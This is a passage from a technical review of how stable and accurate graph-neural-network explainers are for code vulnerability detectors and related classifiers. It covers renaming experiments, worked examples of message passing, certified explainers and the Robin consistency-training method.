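Hu and colleagues also measured how much the six explainers agreed with each other. For each explainer, they averaged the Dice score between its explanation and those of the other five for the same function and detector. Average agreement stayed below 35 per cent in every case, and below 25 per cent for Reveal, which is close to chance. It rose slowly as the explanations grew, but agreement between random explanations would also rise.

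Switching from PGExplainer to another explainer therefore changes the explanation more than renaming every variable does. For GNNExplainer, the two effects may be about equal. Explainers agree more closely on some functions than they do on average. In the JBIG2 function (the decoder example from the previous section), PGExplainer and SubgraphX picked the same eight lines.

To measure stability under retraining, Hu and colleagues trained a second version of each detector with different settings and compared the explanations of functions that both versions classified correctly. They chose changes that a user with a smaller graphics card might have to make, such as a different batch size. Some of the pairs are only loosely similar. The second versions of Devign and Reveal have four rounds of message passing instead of six, so information travels less far through the graph. Reveal's recall fell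 from 82 to 67 per cent, although its F1 score fell by less than five points.

SubgraphX was the most stable, at around 80 per cent on three of the four detectors. GNN-LRP, DeepLIFT and GNNExplainer averaged less than 40 per cent. Hu and colleagues conclude that mask- and search-based explainers are more stable as a group, because they work on the input and depend less on the detector's internals. GNNExplainer fits this conclusion badly, because it scored 100 per cent on IVDetect. If its average covers all four detectors, it must have averaged less than 20 per cent on the other three, which is no better than chance.

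The 100 per cent overlap is hard to reconcile with the renaming results. The second IVDetect used vectors of 256 numbers to represent code, and the first used 200, so every node started from a different vector. GNNExplainer still returned exactly the same nodes for every function. Renaming changes only part of the nodes' contents and leaves the shape of the graph alone, yet it reduced the overlap to less than 25 per cent on the same detector. Hu and colleagues don't comment on this. One of the two figures may come from a fault in the set-up, and until someone repeats the runs, GNNExplainer's place at the bottom of the ranking is less certain than it looks.

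### Locating the vulnerability

Hu and colleagues measured localisation accuracy in two ways. The stricter one is the Jaccard score between the explanation and the full set of lines that make up the vulnerability. The looser one counts an explanation as correct if it includes any line that the patch modified.

No explainer reached 70 per cent on either measure. GradCAM and DeepLIFT scored highest, while PGExplainer and SubgraphX scored lowest, clearly below GNNExplainer. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one for steadiness, as the next table shows for all six explainers.

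| Explainer | Overlap after renaming | Stability under retraining | Localisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | highest, just over 60% at best | better than GNNExplainer | among the two worst |
| SubgraphX | between the extremes | highest, about 80% on three detectors | among the two worst |
| DeepLIFT | about 60% on IVDetect, 50% on the rest | below 40% on average | among the two best |
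| GradCAM | similar to DeepLIFT | poor | among the two best |
| GNN-LRP | similar to DeepLIFT | below 40% on average | close to the two best |
| GNNExplainer | lowest, below 25% | below 40% on average, 100% on IVDetect | better than PGExplainer and SubgraphX |

An explanation can easily satisfy the looser measure by chance. If it picks a fifth of the nodes at random, it will include at least one of r modified nodes with probability 1 − 0.8ʳ, which is 20 per cent for one node, 49 per cent for three and 67 per cent for five. Hu and colleagues report no random baseline, so a score of 60 per cent could be well above chance or below it, depending on how many nodes the patches modify.

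They attribute the poor localisation of the mask- and search-based explainers to the weakness of the detectors. Such an explainer removes part of the graph and runs the detector again, and a detector with a precision of 53 per cent will often be wrong about what is left. That may be why these explainers miss the bug. The explainers may still describe the model accurately, because an explainer is meant to explain the detector's behaviour, including its wrong predictions on reduced graphs.

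Hu and colleagues advise improving the detectors before trying these explainers again. Explanations were generally better for IVDetect than for Devign, which they take as a sign that better detectors get better explanations. But IVDetect has a higher F1 score because it flags more functions, both vulnerable and non-vulnerable. On balanced data, its accuracy would be about 54 per cent and Devign's about 55, so the comparison doesn't support their point.

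PGExplainer is probably both resistant to edits and bad at locating vulnerabilities because it applies one edge predictor to every program. Hu and colleagues argue that using a single predictor reduces the effect of the noise an edit introduces, but that vulnerabilities differ too much from one another for a general pattern to fit. A predictor that has mostly learned what is common to all functions would give stable explanations that reveal little about why the detector reached a particular verdict.

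A 2021 node-removal test by Ganz and colleagues gives some support to this reading. Removing the nodes PGExplainer selected lowered performance by 0.09 for Devign, 0.16 for Reveal and 0.22 for a third detector for Java code. Removing random nodes lowered it by about as much (0.08, 0.18 and 0.19). Ganz and colleagues suspect a different cause, though. In deep GNNs, the node vectors tend to converge towards an average for the whole graph, and PGExplainer has only these vectors to tell one edge from another.

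An edit can also make an explanation more accurate. In the JBIG2 function, the renaming raised GNNExplainer's Jaccard score with the five lines of the vulnerability from 0.20 to 0.33, because the new explanation included the failing test on line 13. DeepLIFT's score fell from 0.45 to 0.36. PGExplainer's stayed at 0.44, nearly as high as DeepLIFT's before the renaming, so the usual contrast between the two doesn't appear on this function. Hu and colleagues don't report localisation accuracy for the edited copies in general, which would show whether edits lead explanations away from the vulnerability or only change which irrelevant lines they include.

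### Controls and missing details

Because the edits are cumulative, only renaming has a result of its own. The drop between ten and fifteen edits could come from the junk code, the deletions, the new order of statements or some combination of them, and every copy also contains the renaming. An experiment with fifteen copies, each with a single edit, would separate these effects. It would also include more functions, since each edit could have its own filter. Hu and colleagues counted a function, even for the renaming result, only if it kept its label through all fifteen edits. They don't say how many functions did.

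More seriously, Hu and colleagues report no repeat runs on unedited code, so some of GNNExplainer's low overlap may come from its random starting values rather than the renaming. Experiments on other kinds of graph suggest that this effect can be large. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), a benchmark of GNN explainers, compares three instances of each explainer on the same network. GNNExplainer was the least stable, with a Jaccard score of around 0.5 between its explanations, equivalent to a Dice score of about 0.67. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) reports that both the accuracy of GNNExplainer's explanations and the edges it selected varied a lot across five runs.

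Neither result is bad enough to account for an overlap below 25 per cent. If repeated runs of GNNExplainer also agreed at 0.67 on code graphs, most of the loss would still come from the renaming. But the graphs and the sizes of the explanations are different, so we can't assume the figure would be the same.

The edge-deletion test by Ganz and colleagues is closer, because it uses code graphs. GNNExplainer scored 0.55 on Devign and 0.58 on Reveal, out of a possible 0.745, so on average it kept about three quarters of its top nodes as edges were deleted. Unless they fixed its random starting values, two runs on an intact graph must have agreed at least about that well. PGExplainer scored 0.37 and 0.57, so GNNExplainer was steadier on Devign and about equal on Reveal. Hu and colleagues found the opposite. The tests differ in kind, since deleting edges leaves the contents of the nodes alone and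 renaming changes only those contents. Still, given both results, it is unsafe to call GNNExplainer unstable, or PGExplainer stable, without saying which kind of change was tested.

Hu and colleagues apparently did not repeat their runs. Ganz and colleagues ran theirs five times, but they measured how much the summary scores varied between runs, not whether the explainer picked the same nodes. An explainer can pick different nodes each time and still have the same average effect on the detector's accuracy, so the small deviations they report for GNNExplainer (0.003 to 0.008 on the node-removal test) can't replace the missing control.

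Hu and colleagues also do not say how they matched nodes between a function and its copies. If they matched them by line number, that could account for part of the drop at fifteen edits, which appears exactly where the edits begin to move many lines. Some earlier edits also add lines, so matching by line number should have lowered the scores a little before that point, and they did fall a little.

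Settling this requires the edited functions or CloneGen, the tool that made them. Hu and colleagues write that they released their dataset and results, including the scores for smaller explanations. CloneGen may be harder to reuse. The repository for the CloneGen paper, *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations*, has what its developers call a simple test version, with a usage example that runs seven numbered edits. They promise to release the rest after the paper is accepted.

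### Studies since 2023

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the renaming experiment on graph-based detectors. Researchers still test these detectors with behaviour-preserving edits, but they record whether the prediction changes and don't examine the explanations. The 2023 averages therefore come from a single study that used one editing tool and one dataset.

More related work exists for the study's localisation results. *Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) compares explanations with crashes instead of patches. It uses a directed fuzzer, which generates inputs meant to steer execution towards the lines an explainer marks. When the program under test crashes, the researchers reproduce the crash and compare the lines it executed with the explanation. An explainer scores well if the code it marks leads to real failures.

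By this standard, explainers designed for graphs did better than general-purpose ones. Hu and colleagues had found roughly the reverse, with the general-purpose GradCAM and DeepLIFT ahead of PGExplainer and SubgraphX. The two standards measure different things. Programmers often patch code where a check is easiest to add, which may be many lines before the crash. In the example from *Hunting for Truth*, a length calculation in the XML library Libxml2 overflows and a later `memcpy` writes past its buffer. The patch only adds two lines between those points, so the vulnerable version contains no patched lines for an explanation to include.

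For the same prediction by Reveal, GNNExplainer marked code close to that crash, while GradCAM marked the line that assigns the miscalculated size. SmoothGrad, a gradient-based explainer that averages over noisy copies of the input, marked two lines in the function that measures the string. The fuzzer also has a limitation, because it can't assess a marked line that no input reaches.

*Beyond Fidelity* (2024) tests five of the six explainers used by Hu and colleagues (all but SubgraphX) on four graph-based detectors. It examines how well the explainers locate vulnerable statements and finds that they sometimes give high scores to statements unrelated to the vulnerability. This agrees with the weak localisation found in 2023. The results don't show whether PGExplainer would again be the most stable explainer after renaming.

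The closest recent test of renaming used language models and a different kind of explanation. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) groups a model's internal representations of code into clusters and measures how similar the clusters remain after an edit. After identifiers were renamed, the average Jaccard score was about 0.67. That is higher than any score Hu and colleagues found, even on the Dice scale, which gives higher scores than Jaccard for the same partial overlap. But clusters built from many pieces of code should change less than a list of nodes from a single function, so the gap is weak evidence about which kind of model is easier to explain.

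## Why changes to the code graph alter explanations

In the 2023 experiment on vulnerability detectors, explanations changed much more after fifteen edits than after ten. Hu and colleagues looked at the program dependence graphs (PDGs) of the edited functions and found a likely reason. The first ten edits barely changed the graphs, while the last five (new constants and definitions, junk code, reordering and deletion) changed them significantly, for example by adding nodes and edges.

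Hu and colleagues inspected the graphs but didn't report how many nodes were added or test a change to the structure alone, so we know only that the graphs and the explanations changed at the same point. Some of the five edits shouldn't affect a PDG much. Swapping two independent statements leaves every dependence in place, and a new constant normally changes only the text inside a node. The inspection also covered only PDGs. Devign and Reveal take graphs that include the syntax tree, where several of the first ten edits already add nodes. If structure were the main cause, overlap should start to fall earlier for these two detectors than for IVDetect and DeepWukong, but Hu and colleagues don't make this comparison.

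The way a GNN calculates its score still gives good reason to expect explanations to depend on the graph. But renaming also changes explanations, even though it leaves the graph unchanged, so the effect of names must be explained separately.

### New names in the same graph

Renaming a variable changes the contents of nodes, and message passing spreads the difference to their neighbours. Hu and colleagues describe how IVDetect also uses the surrounding context to compute each statement's vector. The difference can therefore spread before message passing begins. If `len` is renamed to `d`, statements that have `len` only in their context also start with different vectors.

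A detector can prevent variable names from affecting its vectors by replacing them with placeholders before it calculates the vectors. In the function `store`, the variables `buf`, `src`, `n` and `len` would become `VAR1` to `VAR4`, as would any renamed versions of them. The original and the renamed copy are then the same input, so any difference between their explanations must come from randomness in the explainer. However, the model can no longer learn anything from names, and a name like `len` gives some information about what a variable is for.

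Placeholders don't help as much with other edits. If someone inserts `int spare = 7;` above the declaration of `len`, then `spare` becomes `VAR4` and `len` becomes `VAR5`. All three statements that contain `len` now have different contents, although the edit didn't touch them.

### A worked example with three statements

A very small network is enough to show both effects. Take the test, the assignment and the copy from `store`, and leave out the initialisation to keep things short. One edge joins the test to the assignment and another joins the assignment to the copy. Each statement starts with a single number instead of a vector: 1.2 for the test, 0.8 for the assignment and 1.5 for the copy. In one round of message passing, each statement takes the average of its own number and its neighbours' numbers:

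test: (1.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.00

assignment: (1.2 + 0.8 + 1.5) / 3 = 1.17

copy: (0.8 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.15

The network adds these up to get a score of 3.32 and labels the function vulnerable if the score is above 3.

We can explain the score by calculating how much each starting number contributes to it. The test's 1.2 has a weight of 1/2 in its own average and 1/3 in the assignment's, so it contributes 1.2 × (1/2 + 1/3) = 1.00. The same calculation gives 1.07 for the assignment and 1.25 for the copy, which ranks first.

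If a renaming raises the assignment's number from 0.8 to 1.0, its contribution rises to 1.33, which is now higher than the copy's. The score rises to 3.58, but the label stays the same. The assignment is especially sensitive to such a change because it has two neighbours, so its number enters three averages, while the other numbers enter only two.

For the structural edit, go back to the original names and add an unused declaration inside the `if`:

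```c
    if (n > 0) {
        int spare;
        len = n + 1;
    }
```

The test controls whether the new line runs, so the declaration becomes a neighbour of the test. Let its number be 0.

| Statement | Number | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1.2 | 1.2 × (1/2 + 1/3) = 1.00 | 1.2 × (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 1.40 |
| Assignment | 0.8 | 0.8 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 1.07 | 0.8 × (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2) = 0.93 |
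| Copy | 1.5 | 1.5 × (1/3 + 1/2) = 1.25 | 1.5 × (1/3 + 1/2) = 1.25 |
| Declaration | 0 | | 0 |
| Score | | 3.32 | 3.58 |

The test now ranks first, and the declaration itself contributes nothing. An explanation limited to one statement would have changed completely, even though the program's behaviour, the label and the three original numbers are all unchanged.

The result depends on how the network combines neighbours. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph convolutional network, which divides what node i receives from node j by √(dᵢdⱼ) instead of taking a plain average. Here d is a node's number of neighbours, counting the node itself. With this rule and no learned weights, the copy in the example stays first, but its lead over the test shrinks from 0.27 to 0.07.

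### How added code affects the other statements

Part of the change in the example is dilution. The test used to average two numbers and now averages three, so its value falls from 1.00 to 0.67. The assignment's share of that average drops from a half to a third, which is the only reason its contribution went down. A network that adds up neighbours instead of averaging them would have no dilution, but the test would still overtake the copy because the test's number now also enters the total through the declaration.

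That happens in pooling, the step that merges all nodes into one result. The declaration has an average of 0.60, all of it from the test, and the network adds this to the score. Reveal also pools by addition, so every inserted node can add to the result. With mean pooling, the mean in the example would instead fall from 1.11 to 0.90. If the threshold were 1, the label would change and a tester would drop the function. Devign, as Ganz and colleagues describe it, uses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest values. A junk line then has no effect at this step unless it produces a new maximum, which replaces the old one.

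Edits can also change the paths along which information travels. The junk line `len = len + 0;` moves the test one step further from the copy, so a network with two rounds of message passing no longer carries information between them. With six rounds the information still arrives, but through one more statement. An edit can also add a path without adding a node. Writing `len + 0 * n` in the call to `memcpy` makes the copy depend directly on the parameter `n`, at least for a tool that doesn't simplify the expression.

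GNN-LRP scores each of these paths, or walks, separately, and their number grows fast. The three-statement graph has 577 walks of six steps, if a step may stay on the same node. Adding the unused declaration raises this to 1,220, so a single junk line more than doubles the number of walks among which the explainer divides the score.

Explainers that learn a mask have a different problem. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* writes their common objective as

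L(M) = l(f(G_M), y) + C(M),

where M holds one value for each edge, G_M is the graph faded by those values, l measures how badly the model then predicts the label y, and C is a constraint on the mask, such as a penalty for its size. The explainer minimises L and keeps the k edges with the highest values. A new edge adds a value to M and changes both terms, so the best values for the old edges may change as well. Fixing the random seed helps less than one might think. After a renaming, the same random starting values go to the same edges. After an insertion the list of edges is longer, and the starting values may end up on different edges.

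SubgraphX searches through connected pieces of the graph, and a graph with more nodes has more of these pieces. A chain of three statements has six connected pieces, and a chain of four has ten. In larger, denser graphs the number can grow exponentially, so a search with a fixed number of steps covers a smaller share of the pieces.

On top of all this comes the percentage budget, which admits more nodes as the graph grows.

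### How sensitive each explainer is

The same edit can change the order of one explainer's scores but not another's. The next table scores the worked example in three ways, before and after the insertion. The first score is the contribution calculated above, which matches DeepLIFT's in a linear network like this one if the reference input is all zeros. The second is GradCAM, which here returns each statement's value after message passing. The third is the drop in the network's score when we remove the statement and its edges and run the network again. This is a simple stand-in for explainers that remove parts of the graph.

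| Statement | Contribution | GradCAM | Drop on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1.00 → 1.40 | 1.00 → 0.67 | 1.02 → 1.28 |
| Assignment | 1.07 → 0.93 | 1.17 → 1.17 | 0.62 → 0.88 |
| Copy | 1.25 → 1.25 | 1.15 → 1.15 | 1.32 → 1.32 |
| Declaration | 0 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Only the first method changes its top statement. GradCAM's ranking stays the same, with the assignment first. Removal keeps the copy in first place, but the copy's lead over the test falls from 0.30 to 0.03. Removal can also let junk code into an explanation. It gives the declaration a score of 0.27, even though the declaration's number is 0, because taking the declaration out changes the test's average.

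One small graph is not enough to show that GradCAM is the steadier method. In the edge-deletion test by Ganz and colleagues, which used real detectors, GNN-LRP was the worst method on average, scoring 0.13 on Devign and 0.22 on a detector for Java code, out of a possible 0.745. Ganz and colleagues find this unsurprising because GNN-LRP's walks depend on edges. Ordinary LRP, which doesn't follow walks, did better on the Java detector (0.34) but reached only 0.16 on Devign, so the walks can't be the main reason for GNN-LRP's low score there. Most explainers lost agreement faster on these two detectors than on Reveal. Ganz and colleagues suggest this could mean that the two models rely more on edges than on nodes.

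Integrated Gradients was the most stable method in that test. It averages gradients along a straight line from a reference input, here one with all node features set to zero, to the actual input. A jump in the gradient at one point on this line has a limited effect on the average.

When a program changes, PGExplainer keeps its trained edge predictor, but the node vectors that the predictor takes as input change. If the vectors in a graph are nearly alike, the predicted probabilities are probably close together too, and a small change can reorder them. Ganz and colleagues measured how far apart the node vectors were and got 1.0 for Reveal, 0.88 for the Java detector and 0.21 for Devign. PGExplainer's agreement under edge deletion follows the same order. GNNExplainer's doesn't, since it is lowest on the Java detector. These results fit the explanation, but they come from only three detectors.

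### Overfitting, randomness and gradients

Hu and colleagues attribute GNNExplainer's poor results to the way it fits a new mask to each program, which lets it absorb the noise that an edit introduces. This could happen because a small change to the input can lead the optimisation to a different local optimum, as *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) describes in its work on explanations for networked physical systems. In that paper's experiments, GNNExplainer's scores lost robustness faster as noise increased, and varied more, than those of the explainer the paper proposes.

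Fitting a new explanation for each program cannot fully explain why GNNExplainer does badly. SubgraphX also runs a new search for every program, yet it came out between the best and worst methods in the renaming experiment. GNNExplainer's random starting values are an obvious candidate for another cause.

*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* reports that when GNNExplainer ran five times on the same unedited graphs, two runs differed on average in 37 to 77 per cent of the selected edges, depending on the dataset. In one set of synthetic graphs, the runs agreed on 36 per cent of the edges. Picking edges at random would do about as well, because an explanation there has 5 edges out of about 14. On the worst dataset the agreement was 23 per cent, as low as the overlap that Hu and colleagues found after renaming. Randomness alone could therefore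 account for all of GNNExplainer's loss, although the milder result in *GNNX-BENCH* had suggested that most of it came from the renaming.

Two evaluation frameworks from 2026 score these causes separately. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) has one score for changes to node features, one for changes to edges and one for repeated runs on the same graph. All three are Jaccard scores, and the first two count only changed graphs for which the model predicts the same class. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) also scores repeated runs separately, to identify explainers that users have to run several times. In code, renaming a variable corresponds to changing node features. Inserting a statement adds a node, so neither the node-feature score nor the edge score fits it well.

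For GradCAM, DeepLIFT and GNN-LRP, Hu and colleagues rely on the doubtful claim that small changes to the input do not affect the gradients. Whether this is true depends on the edit and the network.

In the worked example, the gradient of the score with respect to the test's number is 1/2 + 1/3, or 0.83. Renaming can't change this gradient, because the network is linear and the number 1.2 doesn't appear in the expression. It could still change the ranking, since a contribution is the gradient times the number. The unused declaration raised the gradient to 1.17, so changing the graph can affect gradients even in a linear network.

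Real detectors aren't linear. For a small change δ to the input x, the gradient of a smooth network f becomes approximately

∇f(x + δ) ≈ ∇f(x) + H(x)δ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how strongly f curves at x. The gradient stays the same only if Hδ is zero. *From Graphs to Gradients* derives a bound of this kind for its own explainer, whose robustness depends on the local curvature and on the size of the noise.

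Many networks also contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. If a renaming moves a unit's input from 0.01 to −0.01, its output hardly changes, but the gradient through it drops from 1 to 0. In Devign and Reveal, gated units multiply signals together, so the gradient for one signal depends on the value of another. In both cases, the gradients can change while the predicted label stays the same. DeepLIFT avoids the jump at the ReLU because it doesn't rely on the gradient at a single point.

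The claim might still hold approximately for these four detectors if they curve little around most functions.

### Malware graphs and small changes to other graphs

Shokouhinejad and colleagues tested explanations on control-flow graphs, in which each node is a block of assembly instructions and the edges show which block can run next. They recovered the graphs from 2,146 malicious and 510 harmless programs. Their detector was 94.7 per cent accurate, well above the 81 per cent it would get by labelling every program malicious. It is therefore a much better model to explain than the vulnerability detectors of 2023.

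For each graph they made 20 altered copies, ten with some nodes removed at random and ten with some edges removed. The number removed was the logarithm of the graph's size plus one per cent of it, rounded up, so about 17 blocks out of 1,000 if the logarithm is the natural one. They kept a copy if the predicted label stayed the same and the network's vector for the whole graph stayed similar. (As printed, the rule keeps copies with a cosine similarity *below* a threshold of 0.01 to 0.03, which would select very different graphs. They presumably mean cosine distance.)

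These changes don't preserve behaviour, because removing some of a program's blocks makes it do something else or stops it from running. The test holds only the label constant.

The study measures fidelity, meaning how much the prediction changes when the model gets only the selected part of the graph, or everything except that part. It defines consistency as the difference between the highest and lowest fidelity across the altered copies, and doesn't compare the explanations with each other either. An explainer could therefore select a different part each time and still get a perfect consistency score, as long as all the parts had the same fidelity. The narrow ranges for Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients show that the fidelity of their explanations was steady, but the blocks in those explanations may have changed.

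The usual way to turn edge scores into an explanation is to keep the highest-scored edges, which often leaves disconnected fragments. Shokouhinejad and colleagues instead start from the highest-scored edge and repeatedly add the highest-scored edge connected to those already selected. For GNNExplainer, this nearly doubled the detector's accuracy on the selected part at most sizes and made the fidelity scores much steadier. Its effect on the overlap of explanations could be mixed, because an edit that changes the highest-scored edge also changes where the selection starts.

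*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* studies the worst case, in which an adversary deliberately manipulates the explanation. The adversary may add or remove two edges, but must keep the original explanation's edges and leave the model's correct prediction unchanged. The next table gives the percentage of explanatory edges that changed on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, for two random edges and for two edges chosen by the stronger of the paper's two methods.

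| Explainer | Random edges | Chosen edges |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 34.6 | 64.8 |
| PGExplainer | 44.7 | 64.8 |
| GSAT (also mask-based) | 26.1 | 69.9 |
| CAM (decomposition) | 18.5 | 37.5 |
| SA (gradient) | 17.7 | 53.5 |
| GraphSVX (surrogate) | 14.9 | 34.5 |
| GEM (generative) | 11.4 | 39.5 |

The adversary chose the edges to mislead mask-based explainers, but the same changed graphs also affected all the other kinds of explainer in the last four rows. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) found the same effect with a different method. Changes optimised against PGExplainer also altered the explanations from GradCAM, GNNExplainer and SubgraphX.

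The column for random edges is more relevant to ordinary code edits, since a programmer who renames a variable or adds a line isn't trying to mislead anyone. Mask-based explainers did worse than the others in that column, and PGExplainer did worst, although it was the most stable in the renaming experiment. This ranking doesn't hold on every dataset. On a large product network, two random edges changed 21 per cent of GNNExplainer's edges and only 8 per cent of PGExplainer's. GNNExplainer's figures may also include differences between runs.

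Neither paper restricts the changes to those that editing a program could produce. They show that an explanation can change a lot even when the graph stays almost the same and keeps its label. Only tests on code can show how often behaviour-preserving edits have this effect.

### Certified explanations and their limits

A certified explainer comes with a proof that input changes below a stated size can't change its output by more than a stated amount. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* introduced XGNNCert, a certified explainer that works by voting. *ATEX-CF* (2026) credits XGNNCert with the first such guarantee for predictions about whole graphs.

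XGNNCert numbers the nodes and uses a hash function to assign every pair of nodes to one of, say, 70 groups. It then builds 70 graphs, each containing the real edges from one group plus all possible edges, real or not, from about 30 per cent of the other groups. It runs the classifier and an ordinary explainer on every graph and outputs the most common label. The explanation consists of the edges that the explainer most often scores highly in the graphs with that label.

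Every real edge belongs to one group, so adding or removing it affects only one of the 70 graphs. M changed edges can therefore take at most M votes from one candidate and give at most M to another. A lead of more than 2M votes cannot be overturned, and the system uses these leads to calculate how many explanatory edges are certain to stay.

On synthetic graphs with about 16 edges, XGNNCert guarantees that at least two of the correct explanatory edges survive when an adversary changes 6.2 edges on average. In tests where an attack changed two edges, at most 7 per cent of its explanatory edges changed on any of the five datasets, compared with 48 to 84 per cent for an earlier defence without a guarantee. However, XGNNCert has to run the explainer 70 times. Even without an attack, it lowered the share of correct edges in PGExplainer's explanations from 0.55 to 0.47 on one set of molecules and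 from 0.53 to 0.37 on another.

The guarantee assumes that only edges change, so it doesn't cover most of the code edits discussed so far. Renaming changes the contents of nodes, which appear in all 70 graphs, so any number of votes could change. Inserting a statement adds a node and may renumber the nodes after it, which would move existing edges to different groups. Even swapping two independent statements could matter if the numbers follow the order of the code, whereas an ordinary GNN that reads only the PDG would give the same score. When the researchers shuffled the node numbers five times, the accuracy of the explanations stayed fairly constant, but they don't report whether the explanations contained the same edges.

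Other researchers certify only the label. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) covers changes to both edges and node features, again with a fixed set of nodes, for models that classify single nodes. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) covers models that classify whole graphs, as vulnerability detectors do, and can prove that the label stays the same if each node feature changes by at most ε. With such a proof, a renaming couldn't change the label if the vectors for the old and new names were within ε of each other, but nothing guarantees this for names such as `len` and `d`. Even then, the explanation could still change, as it does in the worked example, where the score stays above 3 throughout.

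## Training explainers and detectors to give steadier explanations

In the string-comparison example from the first section, only one of the five most important features was still in the top five after the renaming, which gives a Jaccard score of 1/9, or 0.11. Li and colleagues obtained those explanations by adapting a 2021 method by Zou and colleagues for vulnerability detectors. The method deletes features and records how the prediction changes.

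Robin, published by Li and colleagues in 2023, leaves the classifier as it is and trains an explainer to mark the same features before and after an edit. Two later projects, Coca and VISION, retrain the detector instead, on the theory that a detector that bases its predictions on better evidence will also get better explanations. Of the three, only the Robin paper reports a measurement of consistency under edits.

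### How Robin works

When an explainer deletes features, it gives the classifier inputs unlike anything in its training data. If the prediction then changes, the deleted features may have been important, or the classifier may simply have failed on an unfamiliar input. Robin is also meant to solve this problem, so it trains stand-ins for the classifier, called approximators, on incomplete programs.

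Robin starts training by making edited copies of each program. It describes the program by attributes of its coding style, such as whether the program declares variables globally. For each copy, it picks some of these attributes at random (four in the experiments) and rewrites the code in an equivalent style. It discards any copy that the classifier labels differently from the original.

The next step trains three networks. The explainer network reuses the part of the classifier that turns a program into a vector, and adds a layer with one output per input feature, which marks the k most important ones. One approximator predicts the label from the marked features alone, and another predicts it from all the others. Both have the same architecture as the classifier. Let L_s be the prediction error (cross-entropy) of the approximator with the important features, and L_u the error of the approximator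 with the rest. Training alternates between two phases. In one, the approximators learn to make L_s + L_u as small as possible. In the other, they stay fixed and the explainer minimises

L_s − L_u + L_diff.

A small L_s means that the marked features suffice to predict the label. A large L_u means that the other features are of little use for predicting it. L_diff is a Jaccard distance, 1 minus the average Jaccard score between the explanations of a program and those of its edited copies. For the string-comparison example it would be 0.89. L_diff only requires the explanations to agree, so Robin can train on edited programs whose correct explanations are unknown.

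The last step is mixup, a standard way to create extra training data by blending examples. Robin blends the feature vector x of one program with the vector x′ of an edited copy, usually of a different program, and blends their labels y and y′ in the same proportion:

x_mix = λx + (1 − λ)x′

y_mix = λy + (1 − λ)y′

With λ = 0.7, the target is 70 per cent one class and 30 per cent the other. The blend can't be compiled as a program and has no known explanation. The approximators, again fixed, predict the blend's label from what the explainer marks, and training uses their error to adjust the explainer.

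### Robin's consistency scores

Li and colleagues tested Robin on two classifiers. DL-CAIS, a recurrent network, predicts which of 204 programmers wrote a C++ program and is right 88 per cent of the time. TBCNN, the tree-based network from the string-comparison example, identifies which of 104 exercises a C program solves, with 97 per cent accuracy. Every explainer marked ten features. The scores are average Jaccard similarities between the explanations of the original and edited programs.

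| Explainer | DL-CAIS | TBCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| LIME | 0.059 | 0.096 |
| LEMNA | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| Zou and colleagues | 0.368 | 0.385 |
| Robin | 0.928 | 0.527 |

Chance agreement is close to zero because ten features are a small part of the input, which has about 800 features for DL-CAIS and 200 for TBCNN. These scores are therefore not comparable with the 2023 results for graph-based detectors, where each explanation contained a fifth of the nodes.

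On TBCNN, Robin's score corresponds to about seven shared features out of ten (7/13 = 0.54). On DL-CAIS, its average is 0.928, so the explanations must have had the same ten features in at least 60 per cent of the comparisons, because two sets of ten that differ in one feature score only 9/11, or 0.82.

Li and colleagues report "15.87x higher robustness" for Robin. This figure is the mean of six ratios, which divide Robin's score by the score of each of three competing explainers on each of two classifiers. The ratios are 15.7, 59.1 and 2.5 on DL-CAIS and 5.5, 11.1 and 1.4 on TBCNN. The 59.1 is so large because LEMNA's score on DL-CAIS is barely above random. Without that ratio, the mean would be 7.2. Robin scores 1.9 times as high on average as the strongest competitor, the method of Zou and colleagues.

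LIME and LEMNA probably do so badly because their results vary from run to run, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Li and colleagues don't report repeat runs on unedited programs, which would help separate this variation from the effect of the edits.

DL-CAIS identifies authors by their coding style, using the words in their code, and the edits change that style. If an author's habit of declaring variables globally contributed to the verdict and an edit removes it, a correct explanation should change. A score near 1 therefore means either that the edits rarely affected the features that mattered or that Robin's explanations don't reflect such changes.

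Li and colleagues also don't compare explanations across programs, so Robin's explanations may be steady only because it marks much the same features in every program.

### Where the improvement comes from

To find out what L_diff and mixup contribute, Li and colleagues trained versions of Robin without them.

| Version | DL-CAIS | TBCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Full Robin | 0.928 | 0.527 |
| Without L_diff | 0.918 | 0.519 |
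| Without mixup | 0.917 | 0.503 |
| Without both | 0.907 | 0.493 |

L_diff is the only part that directly rewards agreement between explanations, but removing it lowers the score by no more than 0.01. With both parts removed, Robin still scores 0.54 higher than Zou and colleagues' method on DL-CAIS and 0.11 higher on TBCNN. Together, the two parts account for about 4 per cent of Robin's full lead on DL-CAIS and 24 per cent on TBCNN. Li and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

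Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training one explainer for all programs instead of fitting a new explanation to each. This agrees with the renaming experiment on graph-based detectors, where PGExplainer, which is also trained once, kept more of its explanations than the other explainers did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because every version of Robin also has the approximators, which could account for part of the improvement. Training once also doesn't guarantee steadiness, since *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* successfully attacked PGExplainer with small graph changes.

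The type of classifier matters far more than L_diff or mixup. Li and colleagues replaced the recurrent layers of DL-CAIS with convolutional layers, and then with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers. The last two columns of the next table show how often the classifier repeats its original prediction given only the ten marked features.

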